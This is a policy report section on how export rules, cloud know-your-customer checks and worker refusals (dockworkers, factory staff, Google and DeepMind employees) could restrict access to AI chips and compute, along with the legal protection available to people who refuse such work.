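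Only enforcers refuse customers, and they need good records and checks to know whom to refuse. Even with excellent records of a dangerous customer, a provider could keep serving it if no law or contract gave its staff a reason to stop.

Both papers recognise that a customer refused service in one country may go to a provider in another. The scheme would be strongest if the main cloud-providing countries adopted it together, or if the United States could use its control of chips to make foreign providers take part.

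### The proposed rule of January 2024

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for American cloud companies that rent out basic computing power, and for their foreign resellers. They would have had to ask all customers whether they were foreign and verify the identity of those who were, collecting details such as names, addresses and means of payment. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks.

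The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021, at the end of his first term, to stop foreign hackers from using American servers anonymously. Joe Biden added the reporting of AI training in the second, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the proposal's AI reporting but left the 2021 order in place.

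The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. If it hasn't, American cloud companies still have no general duty to carry out the checks proposed in 2024, although sanctions law and their own policies may lead them to refuse particular customers.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The government has since used export controls to regulate cloud access. BIS released an interim rule on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. The Commerce Department said it aimed to prevent companies from circumventing existing controls by renting chips in third countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Megaspeed had supplied Chinese companies this way from data centres in Southeast Asia.

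The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. Countries in that group are under American arms embargoes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

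TechCrunch calculated that 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This figure can be checked against the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was published in January 2025 but never enforced. That rule would have let many foreign buyers receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Multiple Rules Targeting Technology Sector* explains. Infosecurity Magazine's *New AI Rule Aims to Prevent Misuse of US Technology* describes a licence-free allowance of approximately 1,700 advanced chips. Dividing 26.9 million by 1,700 gives about 15,800 TPP per chip, so 12 million TPP is about 760 chips.

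That many H100s would fit in 95 servers, which would draw just under one megawatt, cost about $27 million and make up a tiny part of a modern data centre. The chips could still do the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations needed to train GPT-4, but it would take them a little over two years if they used 16-bit numbers and ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. Newer chips have higher TPP, so fewer of them would reach the threshold.

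The rule limits how much computing power is available at one time, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to count the total a customer had used. An operator can therefore use its current contracts to check whether it is within the limit, without adding up years of bills. But a customer could stay under the limit and train for longer.

Operators can't avoid the threshold just by spreading the chips over several buildings, because the count covers "linked data centres". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites connected so that they work as a single pool. The link can be digital. A Chinese company could presumably still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, though training one large model on them would be much harder.

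Suppose a Taiwanese server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data-centre operator in Spain. The server maker has to obtain information about the operator's own KYC checks, including whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any of the operator's customers. It must also be able to show this information to BIS.

If the operator refuses or can't provide enough information, the server maker must resolve that red flag before shipping. Otherwise, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) sets out, BIS will presume that the company knew of a prohibited use. The company would then need a licence. Its compliance officer therefore has a strong argument against an impatient sales director, because shipping without the customer information would mean taking on the legal risk itself.

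If the answers are satisfactory, she can approve the shipment without a licence. She must also tell the operator that it will need BIS's permission if it later wants to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies covered by the rule.

If the operator agrees a year later to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Spain, which requires authorisation even though the chips haven't moved. The operator has to apply, even if another company imported the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that there is no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

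The operator also has to consider its customers' customers. If a British company trains a model for a Chinese firm, the computing power it uses may count towards the threshold. The same applies if it supplies the firm with a finished model, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

Systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS and the system can't generate new text, images or software. Licensing officers will decide everything else above the threshold case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to most direct chip sales to China.

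A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies in the listed countries must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue. BIS took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, so an operator that applies after 17 December may have to suspend the service or break the rule.

The rule separately requires a licence for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies with American headquarters can still receive them without one if the exporter reports to BIS each month. Holland & Knight adds that a similar requirement now applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

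### Can suppliers comply?

Suppliers have to rely heavily on what data centres tell them. The presumption of knowledge works well against an operator that says nothing, but a dishonest operator can provide a false customer list, as the buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly provided false end-user papers. BIS could send an officer to the site, but counting the servers would not show who was using them from another country. The officer would need account records and someone able to tell whether the records were genuine.

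Honest operators may also struggle to report on their customers. A Spanish company might not want to give its customer list to a server maker that also supplies its competitors. It may also not know which models its British customer has sold, or to whom. Katten advises operators to ban resale in their contracts and to reserve the right to audit and suspend customers. These terms would at least give staff the power to cut off a customer they had caught lying.

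Parts of the rule's wording are unclear. It does not define a "significant volume" for existing services, although lawyers expect the 12 million threshold to apply. WilmerHale notes that it also does not identify the prohibition that the 90-day licences are supposed to lift. Katten found a contradiction between the rule and its introduction. The rule exempts recommendation systems, but the introduction allows them to continue without a licence for only 90 days.

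Law firms also describe the threshold differently. WilmerHale refers to the computing power that the listed countries' companies receive at a data centre, which suggests that their computing power is counted together. Katten describes the amount supplied to a company and advises operators to track each customer group. If Katten's reading is right, a data centre could rent 700 chips to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence.

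More basically, WilmerHale doubts for two reasons whether current law supports every part of BIS's new rule. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, which the House passed but which has not become law. A company that lost a valuable customer might challenge the rule in court on the same grounds.

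According to The Vanguard USA, the rule's text describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". That description fits a control on new shipments better than a control on a server that has been in Spain for three years.

BIS also reinterpreted an existing restriction, saying that suppliers already needed a licence if a company from one of the listed countries was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. Holland & Knight reports that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to come forward, including those that had read it more narrowly.

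Nvidia had told data-centre operators in early November that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. In a data centre with 100 megawatts of H100 servers, a 49 per cent share would be about 38,000 chips, or 50 times the rule's threshold. A large data centre could therefore have met Nvidia's condition and still served a major Chinese AI developer.

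BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS's staff will have to explain and enforce the rule, and the people who wrote it may not be available to settle every doubtful case.

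Foreign governments will affect how well the rule works. China called it economic coercion and promised to protect its own interests. Singapore's ministries said they were discussing the rule's implementation with American officials and looking for ways to keep trusted access for local companies, according to Mediafax's *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*. Shortly before, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia makes those disclosures available, a supplier could compare them with what an operator tells it.

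The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, had already required Chinese buyers to have rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. But a buyer in China has much less reason to fear BIS than a Spanish operator does when it hopes to buy more American chips.

The new rule also does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because the rule applies to exports and foreign data centres. The 2024 proposal would at least have required American providers to identify such a customer.

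### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025, Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli intelligence unit, a rare public example of a major cloud company partly cutting off a military customer. It acted under its own policies, after employee protests and press investigations.

A group of current and former Microsoft employees had been campaigning since 2024 against the company's work for the Israeli military. They called themselves No Azure for Apartheid, after Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In April 2025 two of the company's software engineers interrupted its 50th anniversary celebrations. Microsoft dismissed one of them and made the other, who had already resigned, leave before her notice period ended.

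In May the company said it had reviewed the matter and found no evidence that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

On 6 August the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language website Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had used Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. The journalists drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, led by an outside law firm.

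The protests also intensified that month. Police arrested 18 people at a demonstration at Microsoft's headquarters, and a group later occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four more employees.

On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's business records and did not look at the ministry's content.

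Microsoft disabled only particular services. It kept other contracts with the Israeli military, and Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If so, the unit lost a supplier but kept its data. It had seven weeks between the article and Microsoft's announcement, which was more than enough time to prepare.

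The executives who ended the service had the authority to do so. They controlled the contract and could cite terms the customer had apparently broken. None of the dismissed protesters is known to have switched anything off, and Microsoft did not need their labour to keep the service running.

The timing suggests that the Guardian's report was the immediate cause. Employees had protested for more than a year without getting the services disabled, whereas Microsoft opened a new review nine days after the article and acted on the findings. Smith also credited the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft said it could not obtain because of its customer privacy commitments.

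But this may understate what employees did. The protests had already made the contract embarrassing, so a serious allegation was harder to ignore. People inside Microsoft also contributed to the reporting, and without them executives might never have had evidence to act on. Campaigners can reasonably claim part of the credit, but we can't know whether Microsoft would have done the same without the protests.

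## What happened when workers refused to handle cargo or contracts?

Dockworkers and factory workers have held up weapons and other goods against their employers' wishes, in one case for four years. Technology workers have had less success. In 2018 Google's staff persuaded the company to give up a military contract, but other contractors took over the work. These refusals were all unauthorised, though not necessarily illegal. The workers had no power to forbid the shipments or contracts, so the outcome depended on how much they could disrupt and how soon somebody could bypass them.

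### Power from position

Some workers can stop much other work because of where their job sits in the production process. Researchers call this "positional power". During the 1936–37 General Motors strike in Flint, Michigan, union members occupied a single engine plant, Chevrolet No. 4. *Labor Power and Strategy*, a New Politics review of a 2023 book of the same name, credits that occupation with tipping the strike in the union's favour. A car can't leave the factory without an engine, so the workers in one building could hold up the work of many others.

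In the long interview at the centre of the book, the historian John Womack argues that production is easiest to interrupt where its separate stages join. Even unskilled workers can interrupt it there. Womack's example is the cleaners in an office tower, which soon becomes unusable without them. Skill also helps because it makes workers slow to replace. A data centre's commissioning engineers have both the position and the skill, whereas cargo handlers usually have only the position.

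In *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983), published after his death, the Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure workers' positional power with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A strike in an industry that many others depend on should do unusual damage. According to New Politics, he found that workers in such industries earned somewhat more but were hardly more likely to strike. Perhaps employers paid them more to avoid a strike. If so, a count of strikes will miss some of the most powerful workers, because they seldom have to stop work.

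Perrone's tables describe industries, not jobs. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a paper presented in August 2026, combines similar tables with occupation data to find out which workers have this power. Occupations are the right level for studying human chokepoints, because an essential industry may still employ many people it could quickly replace.

Multiplying the employer's daily loss by the number of days it takes to find a substitute gives a rough estimate of a worker's leverage. On Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures for a large American data centre, a commissioning crew's refusal costs about $10 million if the developer replaces the crew in five days, and about $178 million if the search takes three months. The developer has a much stronger reason to negotiate when the search is longer, even though the crew's action is the same.

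### Why position is not enough

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright used the term "associational power" for the power workers get from organising, for example in a union. Womack regards it as mostly a result of positional power. Fox-Hodess (2023) disagrees in *No Magic Bullet*, based on her research on dockworkers. Ports are essential to trade nearly everywhere, but dockworkers' unions tend to be weak in countries where other unions are weak, so position is not enough to give workers a strong union. Colombia's dockworkers had a powerful national union until the government privatised the ports in the early 1990s, which destroyed it overnight. Thirty years later, the dockworkers were still trying to win basic recognition.

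Portugal's dockworkers did better when the government tried to open their work to non-union competition after the country's debt crisis. They used targeted strikes, and dockworkers in Spain threatened to boycott ships leaving Lisbon, which helped because shipping companies could otherwise have sent their cargo through Spanish ports. The Portuguese dockworkers also built a broad coalition that included the unemployed, and they won a major victory.

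Fox-Hodess thinks workers with a lot of positional power particularly need such allies. A port strike hurts many businesses and members of the public, so the government has a strong reason to end it. In 2002, after employers on the American west coast locked out their dockworkers during a dispute, President George W. Bush used a federal labour law to reopen the ports. Intervention is politically harder for the government if the public sympathises with the workers.

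Anyone who blocked AI hardware would face the same problem. A government that considers AI vital to national security would be unlikely to let a few cargo handlers hold up shipments for long.

### Coal, oil and AI servers

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that workers won the vote and better social protection partly because they could cut off coal, their country's main source of energy. Coal needed large numbers of people to dig it, load it onto trains and move it through ports. Much of it travelled along a few fixed routes, so miners, railway workers and dockers could stop the supply if they acted together.

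Oil needed far fewer workers for the same amount of energy. Pumps moved it through pipelines, and workers stayed above ground, where managers could watch them. Tankers could change course at sea, and if workers closed one port or pipeline, the company could often use another. Oil workers still went on strike, sometimes with great effect, but it was harder for them to cut off the whole supply.

Finished AI servers resemble oil in this respect because they are worth so much for their weight. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips weighs about 170 kilograms packaged, so the order of a thousand servers for the Emirates, described at the start, would weigh about 170 tonnes and fit on two large cargo planes. At the price in the Earthmade purchase order, the order would be worth about $280 million. Relatively few people need to handle the shipment, and the owner can choose between many airports.

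Data centres are more like coal mines because their construction needs hundreds of workers for many months, and nobody can move a half-finished building to another town. But the building trades show that workers in a strong position may not want to refuse.

### Jet engines in Scotland

In March 1974 Bob Fulton, an inspector at the Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, near Glasgow, noticed that some engines waiting for maintenance belonged to the Chilean air force. They were from Hawker Hunter jets, the type that had bombed the presidential palace in Santiago during the military coup six months earlier. Fulton refused to work on them. His fellow trade unionists supported him, and the workforce of thousands would not service the engines.

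The engines stayed at the factory for four years, much of that time in crates outdoors. The workers carried on with other repairs, so the boycott cost them little pay and Rolls-Royce had less reason to confront them. One night in August 1978, lorries took the engines away.

The boycott worked for so long because Chile could not easily send the engines elsewhere once they were in the factory. A customer who hears about a boycott in advance can pick another repair shop. Fulton was also unusual in knowing, without relying on anyone's word, whose engines they were and what the aircraft had done.

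The effect on Chile is harder to establish. Felipe Bustos Sierra's documentary *Nae Pasaran* (2018) includes interviews with former Chilean officers and makes a good case that the missing engines helped ground aircraft. But Chile's air force had other difficulties getting parts, so the workers' refusal was not the only cause. The workers did not know for decades whether they had achieved anything.

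### South African cargo in San Francisco

On 24 November 1984, members of Local 10 of the American west-coast dockworkers' union began refusing to unload South African goods from the *Nedlloyd Kimberley* at San Francisco in protest against apartheid. They unloaded the rest of the ship's cargo.

The employers could call in other dockworkers, but they came from the same union hiring hall and also refused. Hundreds of supporters gathered at the pier. After 11 days, facing a federal court order and the threat of heavy fines, the workers unloaded the goods.

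The boycott therefore delayed that cargo by only a week and a half. The historian Peter Cole argues in *Dockworker Power* (2018) that it had a much larger effect on the anti-apartheid movement in the Bay Area, and Nelson Mandela thanked the union when he visited Oakland in 1990. A refusal can work as publicity even if it fails as a blockade, and its success then depends less on how long the workers hold out than on whether other people notice and act.

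### The arms ship at Durban

The Chinese ship *An Yue Jiang* reached Durban, South Africa, in April 2008 with about 77 tonnes of weapons for Zimbabwe, including roughly three million rounds of ammunition. Zimbabwe has no coast, so the arms would have had to cross South Africa by land. At the time, Zimbabwe's government was withholding the results of a presidential election, and violence against the opposition was widespread.

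The South African government had approved the transit. The transport workers' union, SATAWU, said its members would not unload the weapons or carry them by road. Human rights lawyers and an Anglican bishop asked the High Court in Durban to stop the shipment. The court granted an order on 18 April, and the ship left the same day, four days after it arrived.

The *An Yue Jiang* never docked, so no dockworker had to refuse an order to unload it. The dockworkers' threat to refuse may have kept the weapons aboard long enough for the lawsuit to produce a court order, and that order may have kept the government from using soldiers or other workers to unload them.

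The ship then looked for another port, while Zambia's president urged neighbouring countries to keep it out. Angola let it unload other goods, but not the weapons. China said the arms would return home. A Zimbabwean deputy minister later claimed that they had reached Zimbabwe, but nobody has produced convincing evidence. Support from other countries mattered because Durban's workers could not have blocked all the other routes alone.

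### Weapons parts in European ports

On 4 June 2025 dockworkers at Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille, said they would not load 19 pallets of machine-gun parts bound for Haifa, Israel. The parts, metal links that join cartridges into a belt, weighed about 14 tonnes. The dockworkers' union, part of the CGT federation, found the container and set it aside, and the ship left without it.

The dockworkers acted after the investigative news site Disclose reported on the shipment. Disclose also reported that similar parts had already passed through the port that year. Dockworkers had apparently handled some of them without knowing, since containers look much the same whatever is inside. The French government had previously said that Israel could only re-export such parts and not use them itself, but nobody on the quay could check that either.

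In September 2025 the port of Ravenna, in Italy, turned away two lorries reportedly carrying explosives for Israel after dockworkers raised the alarm. Local politicians supported the decision. The workers had no authority to turn the lorries away themselves, but they alerted people who did. Alerting someone with authority may be a better model than a boycott for a handler who notices something suspicious about a crate of servers.

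Other actions had less clear results. Sweden's dockworkers' union announced a blockade of military trade with Israel in early 2025, and an employer in Gothenburg dismissed the union's deputy chairman. Unions from several Mediterranean countries called a joint day of action in ports for 6 February 2026. Joint action could stop a shipper from switching to another port, but the shipper can easily wait if the action lasts only one day.

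### Tesla's number plates

The Swedish campaign against Tesla covers many more chokepoints. The metalworkers' union, IF Metall, called a strike of Tesla's mechanics on 27 October 2023, after the company refused to sign a collective agreement. Not all of Tesla's roughly 130 mechanics in Sweden joined. Swedish law lets other unions strike in sympathy, and several did. Dockworkers stopped unloading Teslas, electricians stopped repairing the company's chargers and postal workers stopped delivering its mail.

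The postal action unexpectedly held up number plates for new Teslas. The Swedish Transport Agency issues the plates and sends them through PostNord, the national postal company, and companies cannot lawfully make their own. Tesla sued both the agency and PostNord. A district court told the agency to let Tesla collect the plates, but an appeals court blocked that order.

Tesla's cars still got their licence plates, even though the plates looked like an ideal chokepoint, with one issuer and one delivery company. This was reportedly because the postal workers had only stopped mail for Tesla, so the agency could send the plates to other addresses. Tesla also hired replacement mechanics and brought in cars by lorry from ports in other countries, even though unions in Denmark, Norway and Finland had announced sympathy action.

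After two years, about 70 mechanics were still on strike. The campaign had made business more expensive and awkward for Tesla, but the company had not signed a collective agreement. Its Swedish sales fell sharply in 2025, but they also fell in countries without a strike, partly because of anger at Elon Musk's politics.

| Refusal | Who refused | How long | Way round it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
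| Chilean jet engines, 1974 | Factory workforce, after one inspector objected | Four years | Lorries removed the engines at night | Long delay |
| South African cargo, 1984 | Successive crews from one union local | 11 days | Court order | Short delay; wide publicity |
| Arms for Zimbabwe, 2008 | Transport union, by threat | Ship left after four days | Ship sought other ports | Arms probably went back to China |
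| Gun parts for Israel, 2025 | Dockworkers at Fos | Cargo missed its ship | A later ship or another port | Delay; final outcome unclear |
| Tesla in Sweden, from 2023 | About 70 mechanics, plus other unions | More than two years | Road transport, other addresses, new staff | No agreement after two years |

### Google and Project Maven

In spring 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract, which ended the following March. Google then published AI principles that ruled out building weapons.

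Only a small part of Google's workforce was involved in the project, so the signatories' leverage came mainly from Google's wish to keep its AI researchers. An employee at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, told Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that this kind of leverage is indirect, and that workers win by drawing attention to a project and making it more trouble than it is worth.

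Google could also give up this contract far more easily than it could give up its largest customers. News reports at the time put the contract's initial value to Google at about $9 million, although executives hoped for much more later.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took a leading role, and in 2024 the US government awarded it a $480 million contract for the system. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* notes that the military has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war. Google's staff changed what their company did, but at most they delayed the technology, and it would be hard to show by how much.

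In February 2025, Google removed from its website its promise not to build weapons, less than seven years after making it. The promise had seemed to be the permanent part of the victory.

### The sit-ins against Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a cloud and AI contract with the Israeli government worth about $1.2 billion. On 16 April 2024 Google workers held sit-ins against it at offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google dismissed 28 people that week and more soon afterwards. The protest group No Tech for Apartheid puts the total at about 50, but according to the newsletter HR NEWS, an article in May 2026 still reported 28.

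Google said the workers it dismissed had disrupted its offices and made colleagues feel unsafe. Some of those workers replied that many of them had not entered the buildings. They complained to the US labour board, but no outcome is public.

The protesters occupied offices, while the cloud service ran in data centres elsewhere without their help. Google lost little by dismissing them, whereas giving in would have meant losing a contract worth over a hundred times the reported initial value of Maven. Journalists have reported that the contract forbids Google and Amazon to restrict how Israel uses their products. If so, Google could not have cut off services to an Israeli military unit, as Microsoft did, without breaking the agreement.

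Sofia Liguori, a researcher at DeepMind in London, said she first learned of Nimbus from news of the dismissals, an effect Google presumably did not intend. She later helped to organise her colleagues.

### The union campaign at DeepMind

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind's London offices voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition. Recognition would give the CWU and a second union, Unite, the right to negotiate for the staff there, about 1,200 people at the latest count.

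The 98 per cent refers only to people who had already joined the CWU, as Nolan points out, so it doesn't measure support across the whole office. Staff who join a union generally want it recognised, but a ballot of all staff can go the other way. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) reports that the games company's UK employees rejected recognition in November 2026 by 75.3 per cent to 24.7, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent. DeepMind's staff may well vote differently, but its organisers shouldn't take the result for granted.

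They want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries, bring back its promise on weapons and create an independent ethics body. They also want each employee to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

That last demand would authorise such refusals, so a researcher could decline a targeting project without risking her job. The company would have to give the work to someone else, which might be easy. If the project needed 20 people and 300 of the 1,200 staff had the right skills, more than 280 of them would have to refuse before the project ran short. The right would protect the person who refuses much more reliably than it would stop the project, unless the necessary skill was very rare.

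If 50 people refused the same assignment and the company had to report the number to an ethics body, outsiders might still learn that something was wrong. At present, an employee who quietly asks to change teams leaves no such record.

### Would a research strike work?

DeepMind staff have also discussed "research strikes". According to Computer Weekly, those taking part would stop doing work likely to bring significant improvements to Google's main products, such as the Gemini assistant. They might otherwise carry on as normal.

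Such a strike would delay Google's next model, and Google could lose customers if a rival released a better one. But the military would keep the models it already had, and Gemini would go on answering questions. Managers would struggle to prove that someone was taking part, since even a hard-working researcher can go months without a good idea. A strike that managers can't detect puts no pressure on them, though, so the strikers would have to announce it.

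The organisers and Liguori argue in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) that Google could not easily withstand a strike. Researchers with their skills are rare, and the technology changes so fast that new recruits might struggle to catch up. Google worries enough about losing staff that it has not laid anyone off at DeepMind for years. Liguori adds that AI models need constant maintenance.

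There are reasons to doubt this. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their bargaining position since 2018. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, counts nearly 400,000 technology workers laid off since the start of 2025. Most of them were not leading AI researchers, so DeepMind's staff may be safer than that total suggests. But the company has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe that could take over some of the work.

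Even a successful strike might leave the Pentagon with plenty of AI, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have signed similar agreements. Anthropic was the one leading laboratory that refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. A campaign that covered only Google would probably only change which company supplies the military, as happened with Maven.

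The theory of positional power may also apply less well to research than to ports. PM Press' *Labor Power and Strategy* (2024), another review of Womack's book, questions whether ideas developed for industry and transport carry over to work that relies less on expensive equipment. AI is an odd case because its researchers depend on some of the most expensive equipment in the world. If they stopped using it for a month, Google would have to find other uses for the chips or leave them idle, which would add to the cost of a strike.

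### Where recognition stands

On 19 May 2026, Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a public conciliation service. This opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). If the talks fail, the unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition.

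Unite and the CWU had sought recognition at Google UK before the new campaign. In November 2025, the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) recorded a decision on their earlier application.

In May, the CWU expected a formal ballot of staff within months (*Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). By 1 December the ballot had not yet taken place, according to Steinhorn. If more people vote yes than no, the unions will negotiate for the whole London office.

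That would not give anyone the right to refuse a project. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the CWU asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and that business strategy is understood to be outside such talks. DeepMind's management also maintains that staff can't bargain over which contracts or technologies they work on. The two sides could agree to more than the law requires, but the unions would need a way to persuade Google.

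The slow recognition process may itself be a disadvantage. *The Perils of Delayed Conflict* (2026) draws on Redwine and Tan's experience of organising in the industry to argue that seeking recognition can hold back workers who already have enough leverage to win. They put off a confrontation to win a vote, then negotiate a contract that normally forbids strikes until it expires. The argument is about American unions, but seven months after the London vote, DeepMind's staff had neither won recognition nor gone on strike. Liguori resigned in October and later said the staff should have stopped work that year.

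The Nimbus protesters confronted Google directly, and Google fired them. Redwine and Tan accept that union recognition and contracts can protect workers in the right circumstances. Waiting for those protections makes more sense for workers the company could easily replace than for a team it can't do without.

Liguori's own refusal shows that one person has little leverage when her job has little bearing on the contract she objects to. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she began what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to avoid working. Her job was to help electricity grids route power more efficiently, so her absence could hardly have affected the military. She had more influence after she resigned, when she revealed publicly that DeepMind's contracts banned researchers for life from criticising the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking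 to change this.

### What the longer-lasting refusals had in common

The workers who held up cargo knew exactly which engine, container or ship they were refusing to handle, so they could still do the rest of their job. As a result, they usually lost less pay and annoyed fewer people than in a general strike. The main exception is the Tesla mechanics, who stopped work entirely and rely on their union's strike pay.

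They also had an organisation behind them. Fulton's refusal would probably have lasted only a day if the next inspector had been willing to pass the engines. In San Francisco the hiring hall kept sending workers who shared the boycotters' views. Google's protesters had thousands of sympathetic colleagues in 2018 but no union that could call them out on strike, and the smaller group who protested in 2024 were easy to fire.

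Workers often depended on outside help, such as Disclose's information about the cargo at Fos or the court order in Durban. In most cases the employer or owner eventually found a way round the refusal, so the best result was usually a delay.

A delay could matter more for AI chips than for ammunition, which keeps for years. Nvidia has recently released a new generation of chips about once a year, so servers that sat in a yard for as long as the Chilean engines would be several generations out of date by the time anyone collected them.

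### The refusals that nobody remembers

Like the smuggling schemes that reach court, these cases are a biased sample. An inspector who stopped jet engines from reaching a dictator is more likely to be the subject of a documentary than one who complained to his foreman and then did the work. Refusal therefore looks more effective than it probably is.

Emily Mazo, a researcher at Columbia University, told Bansal that most technology workers who protested over social issues in the late 2010s had faced retaliation or been ignored. More recent protests over working conditions have also won little. When more than 1,600 people at Meta signed a petition against the company recording their computer use to train AI, it agreed to let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

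Some successes go unrecorded too. An employer that expects its staff to object may turn down a contract before anyone protests, much as the employers in Perrone's study may have raised wages to prevent strikes. A dockworkers' leader might speak privately to a port manager, who then finds a reason not to accept the cargo. We therefore can't calculate a success rate from the known cases, although failures probably outnumber these unrecorded successes.

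No workers in these cases refused to move AI chips over safety concerns, and there is no well-known example of anyone doing so. Supermicro's compliance staff did hold up servers, but they were doing their job and suspected an export violation. A driver or technician may have turned down such work privately, and the public would have no way of knowing.

Perhaps few people in these jobs worry about AI, or those who do look for other work. But even a worker willing to refuse would face a harder decision than Fulton, who could recognise the engines of a warplane. A crate of AI servers looks the same whether the buyer is a hospital or a company training a dangerous model, so handlers would need someone to tell them which buyer it was for, and a reason to believe that person.

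## Is a person who refuses or reports protected, and should they have this power?

American law gives reasonable protection to people who refuse to break the law or who report others for breaking it, but very little to people who refuse lawful work because they think an AI system is dangerous. Training a dangerous model is usually legal, so a worker who refused to help with it would probably risk her job.

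In every US state except Montana, private employment is normally "at will", meaning employers can dismiss staff for any reason that no law or contract forbids. Protection for someone who refuses to handle AI hardware therefore depends on the exceptions, which vary between jobs and states.

### An export compliance officer holds an order

The compliance officer has the strongest legal position, because shipping the order might be a crime. Courts in most states let employees sue an employer who fires them for refusing to break the law. California, where Nvidia and Supermicro are headquartered, also forbids such punishment under section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. The same section protects an employee who reports a suspected violation to a manager or the government, even if reporting violations is part of her job.

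In Texas, an employee would have to prove that refusing to commit a crime was the only reason she was fired. The state's supreme court set this test in 1985, in the case of a deckhand who refused to pump bilge water into the sea. An employer with another plausible reason for firing her, such as missed deadlines, could defeat her claim.

A hold based on a red flag is harder to protect, because the officer suspects a violation but can't yet prove one. In California a reasonable suspicion is enough to protect a report. But a state appeals court held in 2019 that someone who refuses to take part in an activity must show that it would have broken the law. The officer is therefore safer if she also reports her suspicions to her manager in writing.

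### A freight worker will not load a crate

A freight worker with good evidence that a crate contains smuggled chips can use the same state laws, but he has almost no protection if the shipment is legal and he only objects to the buyer.

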